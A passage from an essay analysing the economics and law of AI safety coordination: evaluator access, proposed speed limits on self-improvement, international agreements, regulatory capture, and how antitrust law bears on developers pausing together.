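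The wider agreement would be meant to stop developers in China and elsewhere from speeding up while American companies held back, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei also raised the possibility of a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to give evaluators similar access.

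The table gives a rough assessment of how profitable each part of Amodei's plan would be for a developer acting alone, and how others could check that the developer was complying.

| Proposal | Likely net return to a developer acting alone | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Access for evaluators | Unclear; customers may value the reports | Evaluators can report when a company denies them access |
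| Common safety standards | Positive for reliability; negative for tests of catastrophic capabilities | Evaluators can compare a company's work with the standard |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Negative in a close race | Evaluators would need to see internal research and agree on how to measure its speed |
| Agreement with other countries | Negative if foreign rivals do not slow down | Inspectors would need access to foreign companies |

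Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving evaluators access without waiting for the rest of the industry. Evaluator access is the part of safety work that is easiest for a company to adopt alone and most likely to reassure its customers. The parts that would require slower development depend on other companies joining in, as one would expect of work with a negative private return.

Evaluators could still help with those parts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep slowing down together when they can hide their progress. Evaluators inside a company could make progress harder to hide. They would need access to unreleased models and internal research, because a developer could obey limits on its products while moving faster in private.

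An international agreement would be the hardest to verify. It may also be the most important for dangers that depend on the least careful developer, since one company outside the agreement could undo much of the protection.

### Why companies support common rules

Companies may want common rules because competition stops them from being as careful as they would like. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, according to the Associated Press. If the companies stop, less conscientious developers may take their place, and if they continue, they may contribute to enormous harm. Like the developers in the original prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely support a rule that it would not follow if others didn't.

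Rules can also protect established companies. Han and colleagues note the concern that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to compete and leaves the market to a few large companies. If meeting a rule costs $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%. A speed limit could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

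Private returns make it harder to interpret a company's support for safety rules. A developer that already uses a filter because it is profitable loses nothing if the law requires one, and may gain if the filter is more expensive for its rivals. Similarly, when the United States began asking other countries in 1983 to ban CFCs in spray cans, it had already banned most such uses at home, so the proposal would cost it little.

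A company's support for a rule of this kind is weak evidence that it would accept a rule on unprofitable safety work. Support for a rule that would delay its own next model or stop it from selling a popular feature would be stronger evidence. Amodei has called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing of leading models. Such tests could delay Anthropic's releases, but they would also delay its rivals' releases.

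A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. DuPont probably hoped to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. Self-interest is a larger problem when companies write the rule's details, because they can leave out the work that would cost them most.

### Limits set by antitrust law

Developers that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which protects customers from competitors that cooperate to raise prices or restrict supply. In his plan, Amodei asks the US government to consider waivers so that companies can coordinate on safety. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. If competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits.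 They judge most other agreements by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

Felstead applies this to Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
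| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable |
| Each developer promises a shared auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain; a court might agree to weigh the benefits |
| The law requires developers to pause | None for complying |

Agreements on unprofitable safety work are especially exposed to this risk, because much of that work involves delaying or withholding a product. Joint research and testing are usually easier to defend. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without agreeing to delay or withhold any of them. But an agreement to keep prices high enough to pay for safety research could be illegal even if its purpose is good.

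A promise by federal agencies not to prosecute might not fully protect companies, since state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases. Full protection would probably require legislation. But if the exemption were too broad, companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices up or delay products that carry little risk.

A pause required by law avoids the antitrust problem and makes it much harder for a developer to drop out. But it applies only where the government can enforce it, so American developers would still have the worry about foreign rivals that Amodei wants governments to address.
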